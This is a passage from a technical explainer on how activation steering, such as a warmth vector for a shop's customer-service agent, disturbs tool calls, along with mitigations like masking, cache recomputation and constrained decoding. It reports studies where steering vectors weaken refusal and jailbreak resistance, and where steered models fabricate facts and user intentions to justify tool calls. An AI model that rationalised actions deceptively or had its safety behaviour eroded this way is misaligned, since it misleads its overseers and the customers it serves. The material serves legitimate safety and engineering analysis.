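The shop's warmth vector comes from replies to customers, none of which contains a tool call. It could still affect calls by changing tokens that have only one acceptable value, overlapping with the direction that controls the decision to act, or altering the cached keys and values that later tokens attend to.

Overlap between vectors has the best causal evidence, but that evidence comes from safety and tool-call vectors, not tone vectors. The idea that steering pushes on rigid tokens rests on a calculation that fits several results, though nobody seems to have checked it by measuring a steered call token by token. Steering also spreads through the cache because of how attention works, but how that spread affects tool calls is unknown.

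### A constant push on tokens that can't vary

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance, such as the quotation mark that should close `"A-1047"` and a comma that would break the call. If the right token leads by a margin $m$, and the software samples at temperature 1 (using the model's probabilities unchanged), the chance of the wrong token is

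$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The table applies this to a call with 60 structural tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score.

| Margin | Error rate per token | Calls that survive, sampling | Calls that survive, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 34% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.05% | 100% |
| −1 | 73% | Almost none | 0% |

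If steering cuts the margin from 8 to 4, an agent that samples loses about two thirds of its calls. An agent that decodes greedily loses none until the margin crosses zero, and then it loses all of them. The same steering does little harm in the message to the customer, where the likeliest words might be "sorry" and "afraid" and either is acceptable.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every structural token has the same margin. Real margins vary, so if an agent uses greedy decoding, its tool calls would fail at different steering strengths. Each call would fail once steering overcame the smallest margin among its structural tokens.

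The errors are probably not independent either. The broken list that Panahi printed was missing 12 of its 16 quotation marks. If each mark failed independently at 2.4%, the rate implied by Panahi's validity figure, such a list would almost never occur. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models represent how surprising the latest token was, and that steering towards high surprise spread the next prediction over more tokens. One misplaced comma could therefore make another error more likely, which is one reason errors might cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering would leave more calls intact but make the broken ones harder to repair.

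### Is the push really constant?

The best support for a constant push comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, and steered it towards personas such as a narcissist. The prompts also contained up to 128 example answers in character. With $N$ for the number of examples, they modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as

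$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

where $b$, $a$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. For two competing tokens, the log-odds are the margin, so each unit of steering strength moves the margin by the same amount $a$. The model's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Because the probability follows an S-shaped curve, a small increase in strength near the crossing point can change the behaviour abruptly.

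Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, and the pattern did not hold at large steering strengths. Individual inputs are less regular. Braun tracks the share of "anti-steerable" inputs, on which the vector moves the logit difference the wrong way. The brackets in a tool call may also behave differently from "Yes" and "No". If they follow the same equation, a long history of well-formed calls in the prompt would raise the margin and make later calls harder to disrupt. This would be easy to test.

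A vector's direct effect on a margin depends on the tokens involved. If the edit comes at the last layer, and we ignore the final rescaling, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = \alpha\,(e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{wrong}})^{\top} v$$

where $e$ is the vector the model uses to score a token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a measure based on this kind of projection predicts which concepts respond to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. A warmth vector should give high weight to words like "sorry" and similar, low weights to a quotation mark and a comma. At moderate strengths, its direct push on punctuation is therefore probably small, and most of any damage would have to come from what later layers do with the changed activation.

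At high enough strengths, however, a few tokens dominate the predictions, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found when it steered models towards evil, depression and joy. A bracket needed for a tool call could not outrank those tokens. Output can also deteriorate quickly as strength rises. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 of Qwen3.5-27B's responses were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5. Three strengths are too few to show whether the drop is sudden or steep but gradual, and the study doesn't claim a sudden transition. It also scored ordinary text, not call syntax.

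Even without steering, a model is uncertain about some parts of a tool call. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's predictions as it wrote calls to a tool that zooms in on an image. The coordinates had a mean entropy of 0.522, more than twice the 0.229 for ordinary reasoning. If these figures use natural logarithms, 0.522 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 78% and 22%, whose logits differ by only 1.3. Steering could easily change a coordinate while leaving the call's syntax intact.

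This would fit the results for Llama-3.1-8B in *PRISM*, where most of the lost BFCL answers were calls with the wrong function or arguments. But Panahi's model kept the right words and lost the punctuation. The margin calculation could explain either result, given suitable margins. A proper test would record the margins at structural tokens with and without steering, which no published study seems to have done.

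### Overlap with the decision to act

Steering can also change whether the model makes a tool call at all, while leaving the syntax intact. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traced this decision in Qwen3-8B, using pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

The researchers copied activations from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, one layer and position at a time. Copying the activation at layer 24 and the last prompt token produced a call on every held-out "discuss" prompt. They averaged the difference between the two prompts' activations at that point over 300 pairs to get a tool-call vector. Adding it to "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" prompts did the reverse. This is strong causal evidence, although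 the researchers had kept only pairs in which the verb changed whether the model made a call.

The vector mostly reflects the absence of a signal not to call a tool. The agent scaffold already makes the model likely to call one. The average probability of opening a call was 85% with neutral wording and 0.4% with verbs like "discuss". This tendency depends on the part of the prompt that shows the format of a call. When that part was removed, the probability with neutral wording fell below one in a million. When it was the only part of the scaffold kept, the probability was above 99% with either neutral wording or verbs like "discuss".

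To find what suppresses tool calls, the researchers split the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two prompt types as features more active on "write" prompts. This imbalance appeared in all seven models tested, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3. Many of the "discuss" features push against the tool-call direction, and switching off the five strongest suppressors raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%.

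A steering vector could therefore prevent a tool call without containing anything about tools, by activating features that mark a request as one for discussion. A warmth vector might do this, since warm replies tend to acknowledge feelings and explain things, but that is a guess. The study examined only the opening of a call, so it provides no evidence about broken syntax or wrong arguments.

Even a modest overlap can matter at high strength. With $\hat\mu$ for the tool-call direction scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ for the angle between it and the steering vector, steering moves the activation along the tool-call direction by

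$$\alpha\, v^{\top}\hat\mu = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

If $\alpha v$ is three times as long as the tool-call vector and the cosine between them is 0.2, the shift along the tool-call direction is 60% of the tool-call vector's length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a random vector as long as $\alpha v$ would produce a shift of only about 5%. This helps explain why random vectors rarely change the decision to call.

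### Evidence from safety and persona vectors

Gupta and colleagues provide the closest causal evidence for a safety direction. They derived the direction from chat prompts without tools, then measured the projection of activations onto it when tools were available. In four of their five models, harmful requests had a lower projection with tools than in the matching chat.

Restoring the chat value while the model handled the tool version prevented between 13% (Llama-3.1-70B) and 90% (Gemma 3 27B) of unsafe calls. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, and in only a few did it make a safe call instead. Ablating the direction had inconsistent effects on how often models called tools on harmful requests. Qwen3-14B's call rate fell from 59% to 37%, while Command R 7B's rose from 13.5% to 23%.

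A direction found in ordinary text can therefore change whether a model acts. But some of the change may come from general damage to the model. The researchers checked whether ablating the direction left predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and only Command R 7B passed at the chosen layer.

The evidence for persona vectors is indirect. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model between a persona vector and the refusal direction, while random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero. Such a persona vector pushes slightly against refusal, and weaker refusal could make an agent more likely to act. Each step has some evidence, but no published study seems to have measured the whole effect, from persona vector to tool call.

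### Can similarity between vectors predict side effects?

If overlap alone explained the side effects, a developer could predict them by comparing the warmth vector with vectors for other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour that responded reliably and had a judging model score the replies on all 67.

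Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect. The typical side effect shifted scores by 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, from brief replies to elaborate ones, so a vector that affects one behaviour often affects several others.

Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two vectors is used for steering, while their cosine similarity is the same either way. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

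Ong and colleagues forecast side effects from unsteered text alone. They first fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers above the edit from the activation at the edited layer. For each behaviour $j$, they then trained a probe $r_j$, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^{\top} W v_i$$

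up to a scaling factor. $W v_i$ estimates what the steering vector becomes a few layers later, and the probe measures how much that should change behaviour $j$. Because the formula uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, swapping them can change the answer.

The forecasts had average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity, used in the same way, got 66% to 75% of signs right, and its difference from the method could be due to chance. The method's advantage is clearer for ranking side effects than for predicting their signs. Knowing which behaviours tend to move most under steering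 was better than either method at finding the largest effects.

These results don't measure call syntax or tool choice, because the judge scored written replies. But in Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, the largest side effect in that model. A vector meant to help the shop's agent explain the returns policy might also make it more likely to act without being asked.

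### A conflict over refusal

Similarity to the refusal direction is a common safety check for steering vectors, but two studies found conflicting evidence on whether it works. Ong and colleagues found no useful relationship between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found a strong relationship in five of six models, where similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on jailbreak resistance. It explained almost none in the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

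Ong and colleagues scored replies to ordinary and borderline requests, while the 85% figure comes from harmful requests combined with a simple attack. A vector might weaken a model's resistance to attack without much changing its replies to ordinary requests.

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the safety side effect, Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average side effect by about 15% to 25%. The overlap is therefore one cause, but most of the effect remained. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the part they removed. Either could also be true of tool calls, so making a warmth vector perpendicular to the tool-call vector wouldn't guarantee that the agent still made its calls.

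Steering for format can also affect safety. Xiong and colleagues built a JSON vector from harmless requests, and it weakened safety behaviour.

### Spread through the KV cache

The effects of earlier steering would remain in the cache even if a developer tried to protect a tool call by switching steering off just before the model wrote it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that the effects can also compound when steering continues at every token, because each edit acts on activations that earlier edits have changed.

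A layer's attention reads only keys and values from that same layer, so an edit halfway up the model can't directly change the cache below that point. It can affect the lower layers at later tokens only by changing the text the model writes.

Changed keys can redirect attention. If steering changes a stored key by $\Delta k$, the weight that a given query $q$ puts on that token, before normalisation, is multiplied by

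$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}\Delta k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

An exponent of −1 cuts the weight by 63%. To write the refund call, the model has to copy `A-1047` from the conversation and the argument names from the schema. If attention to those tokens weakened, the call could contain the wrong order number or an invented key. The schema and format text is a plausible weak point, because the tool-call study found attention heads that attend to the format template as the model decides to open a call. But the study didn't steer the template's tokens, so this remains conjecture.

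Yap found causal evidence that steering a model while it processes the prompt affects what it does later. Steering Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards autonomy during the prefill only, at a strength of 2, reduced questions to the user by 0.64 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.76 from steering at every token. Steering only during decoding had no clear effect. However, this model also carries information forward in a recurrent state, a running summary separate from the KV cache, so the cache may not be responsible. The change could also come from the last prompt token alone, which prefill steering includes.

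Zhu and Zhu show why a lasting effect doesn't prove that the cache carries it. When they steered a model towards refusal at only the last prompt token, its reply began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. The cache could explain this, but so could the word "Sorry", since a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. In another test, steering at the start affected the format of an answer that came after the model's reasoning. The opening word is a less likely explanation there, though the reasoning text could still have carried the effect.

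*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports repetition loops in 20-turn chats, and their cause is similarly unclear. The test kept the cache between turns, but the repeated text was also in the conversation, so the cache may have contributed little.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) directly edited cached keys and values to steer a model. Changing the keys cut coherence to 27%, so the researchers switched to changing only the values. This shows that stored keys can be fragile, but ordinary steering is probably less dangerous than this result suggests. Models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, and the edit altered keys after that rotation. Residual-stream steering changes the activation before the model computes and rotates the key, so the position information stays consistent.

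The most direct measurement suggests that steering has only a small effect through the cache. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models to express less doubt, editing activations only at paragraph breaks. The edit changed the probability of the token immediately after a break by a median factor of 793. It could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed very little.

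But paragraph breaks make up only 3% to 5% of the tokens. The shop's warmth vector acts on every token, so nearly everything the model reads from the upper layers of its cache would have changed. An experimenter could measure the effect on calls by processing a conversation with steering, keeping the cache, and having the model write the refund call without steering. Comparing that call with one written from an unsteered cache of the same text would isolate the cache's contribution. No published study seems to have done this for tool calls.

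## Can steering be limited to natural-language text?

A developer can switch the warmth vector off while the agent writes a tool call, so that the vector doesn't act directly on the brackets, argument names and order numbers. Steering can still affect the call indirectly, because it is active when the model begins the call, and the steered message stays in context while the model generates the arguments. No published study seems to have measured whether this masking produces more valid calls than steering every token.

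### The masking rule

Masking multiplies the steering strength by a number $m_t$, which is 1 or 0 at each token position $t$:

$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use the same formula but set $m_t$ from the model's activations. For tool calls, a parser can set it by tracking whether each token belongs to the prompt, the reasoning, a message or a call:

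1. Process the prompt with $m = 0$.
2. Pick the next token from the model's prediction.
3. Pass that token to the parser. An opening marker starts a call and a closing marker is its last token. Similar markers surround the reasoning. Any other output is part of a message.
4. Process the token with $m = 1$ if it belongs to a message and $m = 0$ if it doesn't. Return to step 2 until the turn ends.

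The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the mask at one token affects the choice of the next. The table shows this for the refund example, with simplified tokens.

| Token the model processes | Part of the output | Strength | Token it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Prompt | 0 | `I'm` |
| `I'm` | Message | α | `so` |
| `so` | Message | α | `sorry` |
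| … | Message | α | … |
| `away` | Message | α | `.` |
| `.` | Message | α | Opening marker |
| Opening marker | Call | 0 | `{` |
| `{` | Call | 0 | `"name"` |
| … | Call | 0 | … |
| `A-1047` | Call | 0 | `"` |
| Last `}` | Call | 0 | Closing marker |
| Closing marker | Call | 0 | Marker that ends the turn |

The model predicts everything between the two markers from unsteered positions, but it predicts the opening marker from the full stop after "away", where the vector is still applied. The closing marker counts as part of the call because the model may open a second call right after it.

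The rule works best when a single token always opens a call, as in Qwen3's format. In their work on call rates, Chen and colleagues found no such token for gpt-oss, which selects a channel instead. A call written as a line of Python is even harder to exclude from steering, because the parser can't identify `refund_order(` as a call until it reaches the bracket, and by then the vector has already acted on the function name.

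*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) could run such a mask if a developer connected a parser for the model's call format. It extends vLLM so that developers can control steering by layer, position, token and stage (prefill or decoding). In the paper's speed test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering one layer at every generated token cut batch throughput by 10% for short outputs and 4% for long ones. A mask should reduce throughput only slightly more, since the parser checks only one token at a time. The paper's quality tests covered overthinking and hallucination, but not tool calls.

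### Could the activations set the mask?

Eshraghi and colleagues steer only a fixed share of tokens and compare ways of choosing them. Their simpler gate picks the tokens that are least aligned with the target behaviour. With $u$ for the direction of that behaviour and $\tau$ for a threshold that fixes the share, the rule is

$$m_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ u^{\top}h_t \le \tau, \ \text{ otherwise } \ 0$$

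Their second gate also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short, and steers more often when that average is high. In tests on two base models and three target behaviours, the two gates changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than other methods that steered the same share of tokens. Steering every token made the text less fluent as the strength increased. This is the closest published work to a comparison of masked and all-token steering, but it tested ordinary text.

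In an agent, these gates could make things worse. The tokens of a refund call aren't warm, so a rule that steers the least warm tokens would probably select many of them. The second gate's running average would also rise as the call went on, making steering more likely towards the end.

A gate that responds to unwanted behaviour should be safer. *GAPS* (2026) describes an earlier method, DSAS, that scales the steering by how strongly a probe detects that behaviour. A closing brace is neither warm nor rude, so such a gate might apply little or no steering there. A developer can multiply either kind of gate by the parser's mask, which guarantees a steering strength of zero inside tool calls.

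### The token before the call

Masking leaves the vector on at the position where the model either opens a call or writes more text, and steering at that position alone can reverse the outcome. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* applied a rescaled tool-call vector, built from coding requests, to Qwen3-8B at the last prompt token only. The test requests involved web search, database queries and email. Adding the vector produced a call on all 300 requests that had not led to one, and subtracting it stopped all 300 calls on the matching requests. A random vector of the same length changed none of these decisions.

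That suggests a tone vector would matter at the boundary only if it overlapped with the tool-call direction. Chen and colleagues' heading experiment was less reassuring. They steered Llama-3.1-70B only at the markers that open a heading. On 200 maths problems, the model made 0.24 tool calls per problem with their real vector and 1.68 with a random one. The unsteered model made 3.53 per problem in their main test. The two sets of problems may differ, but steering with a random vector at the boundary seems to have removed about half the calls.

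The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The Qwen3-8B test involved one edit and measured one token. In the Llama test, an edit was made at every heading in a multi-step solution, so there were several chances to change how the solution developed.

The boundary effect also depends on the exact marker. Chen and colleagues built a vector from "Code" headings, then renamed the heading in Llama-3.1-8B's instructions without changing the vector. The vector removed 94.6% of calls under "Code", 91.5% under "Compute" and 55.5% under "Execute". A developer who measures the effect in one call format would therefore need to measure it again in another.

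A well-known result from Wu and colleagues is better evidence for masking than for this leak. They also edited only the last prompt token when they switched a model from one made-up tool to another, but their prompt already included the start of the answer, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. The edited token was therefore inside the call, where a mask would have set the steering strength to zero.

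### Steering the prompt or the output

Masked steering acts only on tokens the model writes, so it can change an agent's decisions only if steering during decoding can. Yap compared the options for applying the autonomy vector in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Each row gives averages over 50 scenarios, and "other calls" again means calls to any tool except the one that asks the user.

| Tokens steered | Strength | Questions to the user | Other calls | Scenarios with no call |
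|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Output only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Output only | 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Prompt only | 1 | 1.52 | 1.04 | 22% |
| Prompt only | 2 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Prompt only | 3 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 72% |
| All | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| All | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| All | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |

Yap's data do not rule out an effect from steering during decoding, although the paper concludes that the effect is zero and that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt. If that conclusion is right, a masked vector would have little influence on whether the agent acts. At a strength of 2, output-only steering cut questions by 29%, or 0.20 standard deviations. With 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anything from a small rise to a drop of about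 0.6. Steering only the prompt produced a drop of 0.64.

The other rows also suggest that steering the output can have an effect when the prompt is steered as well, at least for some traits. At a strength of 3, steering only the prompt left 72% of scenarios without a call, while steering all tokens left 36%. The only difference was whether the vector was present during decoding, and a gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be chance. The tool-use vector showed a gap in the same direction at that strength, 76% against 26%. The deference vector showed no gap at a strength of 2, where the figure was 46% either way.

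Output-only steering may also need more strength than Yap used. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum strength for a Gemma model at 3 when the vector acted on all tokens and 50 when it acted only on output tokens. For a Llama model, the maximums were 3 and 80. Yap tried output-only steering at strengths of 1 and 2, and only for autonomy. A developer who masks the warmth vector and then raises its strength to recover the lost warmth could easily exceed the range Yap tested.

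Chen and colleagues' heading experiment shows that edits during decoding can have a large effect, since editing only the heading markers sharply reduced tool use on maths. Three differences could reconcile this with Yap's result:

- Chen and colleagues tried to change a narrow choice, whether the next step would be code or reasoning. Yap tried to change a general tendency to act or ask, which may depend more on the instructions in the prompt.
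- Their vector came from the same heading markers that they later steered. Yap's came from the last token of a prompt, so it may suit that position better than the tokens of a reply.
- Their models were ordinary transformers. In Yap's, three out of four layers pass information forward in a recurrent state, and the effect of a steered prompt may last longer there.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. The type of vector probably matters most for the shop, and neither experiment used a tone vector.

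### Should the mask cover reasoning?

Reasoning is natural language, but the agent uses it to plan. The rule above leaves reasoning unsteered, and some evidence supports that choice.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's choice to call a tool can be predicted from its activations before it starts to reason. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, was above 95% in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 90% in the fourth. Guessing would give 50%. The probe did worse early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

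A high score doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the probe may only be detecting that some test requests come with no tools, or with tools that don't fit. Wu and colleagues similarly found that, for the choice between tools, a separate text encoder given only the request could predict the right tool about as well as the model's own activations could.

Esakkiraja and colleagues got causal evidence by steering with a vector made from the same early activations, which they applied during both prefill and decoding. The table shows how often steering reversed Qwen3-4B's choice at the highest strength. Each figure is based on 100 cases.

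| Benchmark | Change | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Call → no call | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call | No call → call | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL | Call → no call | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL | No call → call | 53% | 27% |

A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none of the decisions. The tool-call vector worked better when the model reasoned first, so the reasoning didn't counteract the steering and may have strengthened it. One likely reason is that the vector also acted on hundreds of reasoning tokens. But the experiment had no condition in which only the prompt was steered, so the effects of steering the prompt and steering the reasoning can't be separated.

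After steering, the reasoning often contained a made-up justification for the new choice. In one case, the user asked to "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the steered model's reasoning was that setting the volume to 100 was the right response. On When2Call, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those cases, both judged that the reasoning included invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. A developer reading a steered agent's reasoning may therefore find a fluent argument for a refund and no sign that the vector caused the decision.

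Leaving the prompt and reasoning unsteered avoids this problem within a turn, because the agent has mostly made its plan by the time the vector acts. It also gives up some control over tone. Zhu and Zhu found that steering the last prompt token alone can produce much of a politeness vector's effect, and the mask leaves that token unsteered. That token is the riskiest one to steer in an agent that may begin its reply with a tool call, but steering it isn't always harmful. The REVEAL vectors acted only on that token, and the agents steered with them finished more tasks.

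### Prose inside a call

Some tool-call arguments, such as the body in a `send_email` call, are themselves messages that people read. If the mask turns off steering for the whole call, a shop assistant model steered toward warmth sends the customer a warm chat reply and then a flat email.

The parser could switch the steering vector back on inside the email's body, but the schema doesn't mark which fields to steer. Email bodies, search queries and Python code all have the type string, but only the email body should sound warm. The developer would have to label each field by hand.

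Steering would then act within JSON again. At steered positions, the model would have to write each line break in the body as a backslash and an "n", put a backslash before any quotation mark, and close the string at the right point. Some tokenizers also combine a full stop and a quotation mark into one token, so the model can end the email and the string with the same token. The steered JSON that Hsu and colleagues print stayed valid, but their method sets a separate strength for each token.

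### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to protect the opening marker is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu tested steering spans of one and five tokens on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Short spans often kept much of the control that full steering gives and did less damage to general abilities. In the refund example, a vector applied only to "I'm so sorry your kettle" would be off well before the full stop. But Zhu and Zhu started their spans at the last prompt token, and nobody seems to have tested a span that starts at the first word of the message.

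A short span may also need a stronger push. Zhu and Zhu work out the strength $\beta$ at which steering one token $j$ has about the same effect on a later token's attention as steering a whole set of tokens $S$ at strength $\lambda$:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the later token's attention to token $i$. If the later token attends equally to 20 steered tokens, the single token needs 20 times the strength. In practice they chose each strength by the results it produced, since matching attention doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

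A developer could also check the boundary with steering off. Chen and colleagues' heading method detects when a heading is about to form and reruns that decoding step with the vector on. The developer could do the reverse, rerunning the step at the end of each sentence with the vector off to see whether the model would open a call. The refund message has two sentences, so this would take two extra steps. The check has to run at every sentence end, because if it ran only when the steered model opened a call, it would catch needless calls but miss those that steering had prevented. It also relies on the agent opening calls only between sentences, which the developer can confirm from unsteered logs.

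Neither measure removes the steered keys and values that the message leaves in the KV cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* presents a method that steers a model through a one-time edit to its cached keys and values, so these leftovers could plausibly affect the tool call. To remove them, the system can discard the message's cache entries at the tool call's opening marker and process the same text again with the vector off.

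Recomputing a short message's cache entries without steering should take little time because a model processes input tokens in parallel, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains. The prompt was never steered, so its cache entries can stay. However, vLLM's prefix caching divides the input into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and reuses any stored block whose hash matches. If the hash depends only on the text, the server could reuse the message's steered entries. The developer would need to include the steering setting in the hash or turn off reuse for those blocks.

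Steering only the last layer would avoid the cache problem, because no later layer computes keys and values from the edited activation. The vector can affect later tokens only by changing which words the model generates. But its direct effect would stop at the next token, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tool-switching test. A warmth vector applied this way would probably add a few friendly words without making the whole message warmer.

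Processing the message again doesn't change its text. If steering led the agent to write "I'll refund the full £38.50 right away" when the shop's policy allows only half, an unsteered model will still read that promise and may issue the full refund. To prevent this, the developer has to split the turn into two passes. An unsteered pass reads the conversation, makes any tool calls and drafts a plain reply, then a steered pass rewrites the draft for the customer. The first pass never reads steered text in that turn, so the vector can't affect its calls. This also solves the email problem, because the steered pass can write the body as ordinary text and the software can convert it to a valid JSON string.

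Rewriting each message requires a second generation, and the customer sees no reply until the refund has gone through. The rewrite can also introduce errors, such as a different amount, so the software should compare its names and numbers with those in the draft.

It is harder to decide what the conversation history should keep for the next turn. If it keeps the steered message, the acting pass will read that message, but if it keeps the plain draft, the acting pass won't know exactly what the customer saw. Suppose the steered version adds "Let me know if you'd like a voucher as well!" and the customer answers "Yes, please." With only the draft in its history, the agent can't tell what the customer is agreeing to. It is probably safer to keep the steered wording and process it without the vector, even though its promises can then influence later calls.

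## What other measures limit the damage?

Masking keeps the vector from acting directly on a call, but it doesn't check what the call contains. A developer can also block invalid tokens while the model writes the call, steer only when a detector fires, or set a maximum loss of capability before choosing the steering strength. They can also drop the vector and ask for the behaviour in the prompt.

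### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding acts on the model's predictions after steering has already changed them. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A checker adds each candidate token to the text so far and tests whether the result still satisfies the grammar.
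3. The software sets the probability of every token that fails to zero.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

With $p_j$ for the model's probability of token $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the token passes and 0 if it fails, the new probability is

$$p'_j = \frac{c_j\,p_j}{\sum_k c_k\,p_k}$$

In the refund call, `amount` must be a number, so the checker blocks an opening quotation mark and the steered agent can't write `"£38.50"`. But the formula divides every valid token's probability by the same sum, which leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the constraint doesn't correct a wrong digit that steering has made more likely.

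Suppose the steered agent has written `"amount": 38` and must choose the next token. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Result | Steered | Steered and constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.` | The call refunds 38.50, which is correct | 45% | 64% |
| `5` | The call refunds 385.0 | 25% | 36% |
| ` pounds` | The JSON breaks | 30% | 0% |

Every call now parses and fits the schema, and more customers get the right refund. But the risk of paying ten times too much rises from 25% to 36%, because some calls that would have broken now go through with the wrong amount. A broken call pays nothing, and the agent can try again. The refund software should therefore check the amount against the order, which a fixed schema can't do.

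Unsteered models also make calls that fit the required format but contain the wrong function or argument value. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows BFCL calls that satisfied the schema but failed the official check because of a wrong value. *Brief Is Better* (2026) restricted two models to valid function names. When they answered without reasoning first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%. With a small reasoning budget, both always picked the right function, and the remaining failures were all in the arguments.

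In *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, Panahi tested constrained decoding after steering had failed, but only on the fine-tuned model without steering. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 98.0% to 100% of 500 outputs, but F1 fell from 0.900 to 0.858 and the average response took 82% longer.

The 100% also depended on a repair program, which had to fix 13.8% of the outputs. Without repair, only about 86% of the constrained outputs parsed, compared with the 98% that were valid with no constraint. The outputs that needed repair had hit the 512-token limit and stopped partway through the list. A grammar keeps the text valid as the model writes it, but doesn't ensure that the model finishes within the limit. Panahi blames the lower F1 on the strictness of the grammar, but the cut-off lists may explain it better, since the model missed more details (recall fell by 7 points)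 while precision hardly changed.

In a larger test, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) asked six unsteered open-weight models to answer maths, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

| | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested, with constrained decoding | 92.2% | 55.7% |

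Accuracy didn't rise with validity partly because the scoring gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken. If a shop's agent puts the correct refund amount in a call that can't be read, the refund isn't paid, so the extra validity would help the shop more than this table suggests. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can affect which answers are possible as well as how they are formatted.

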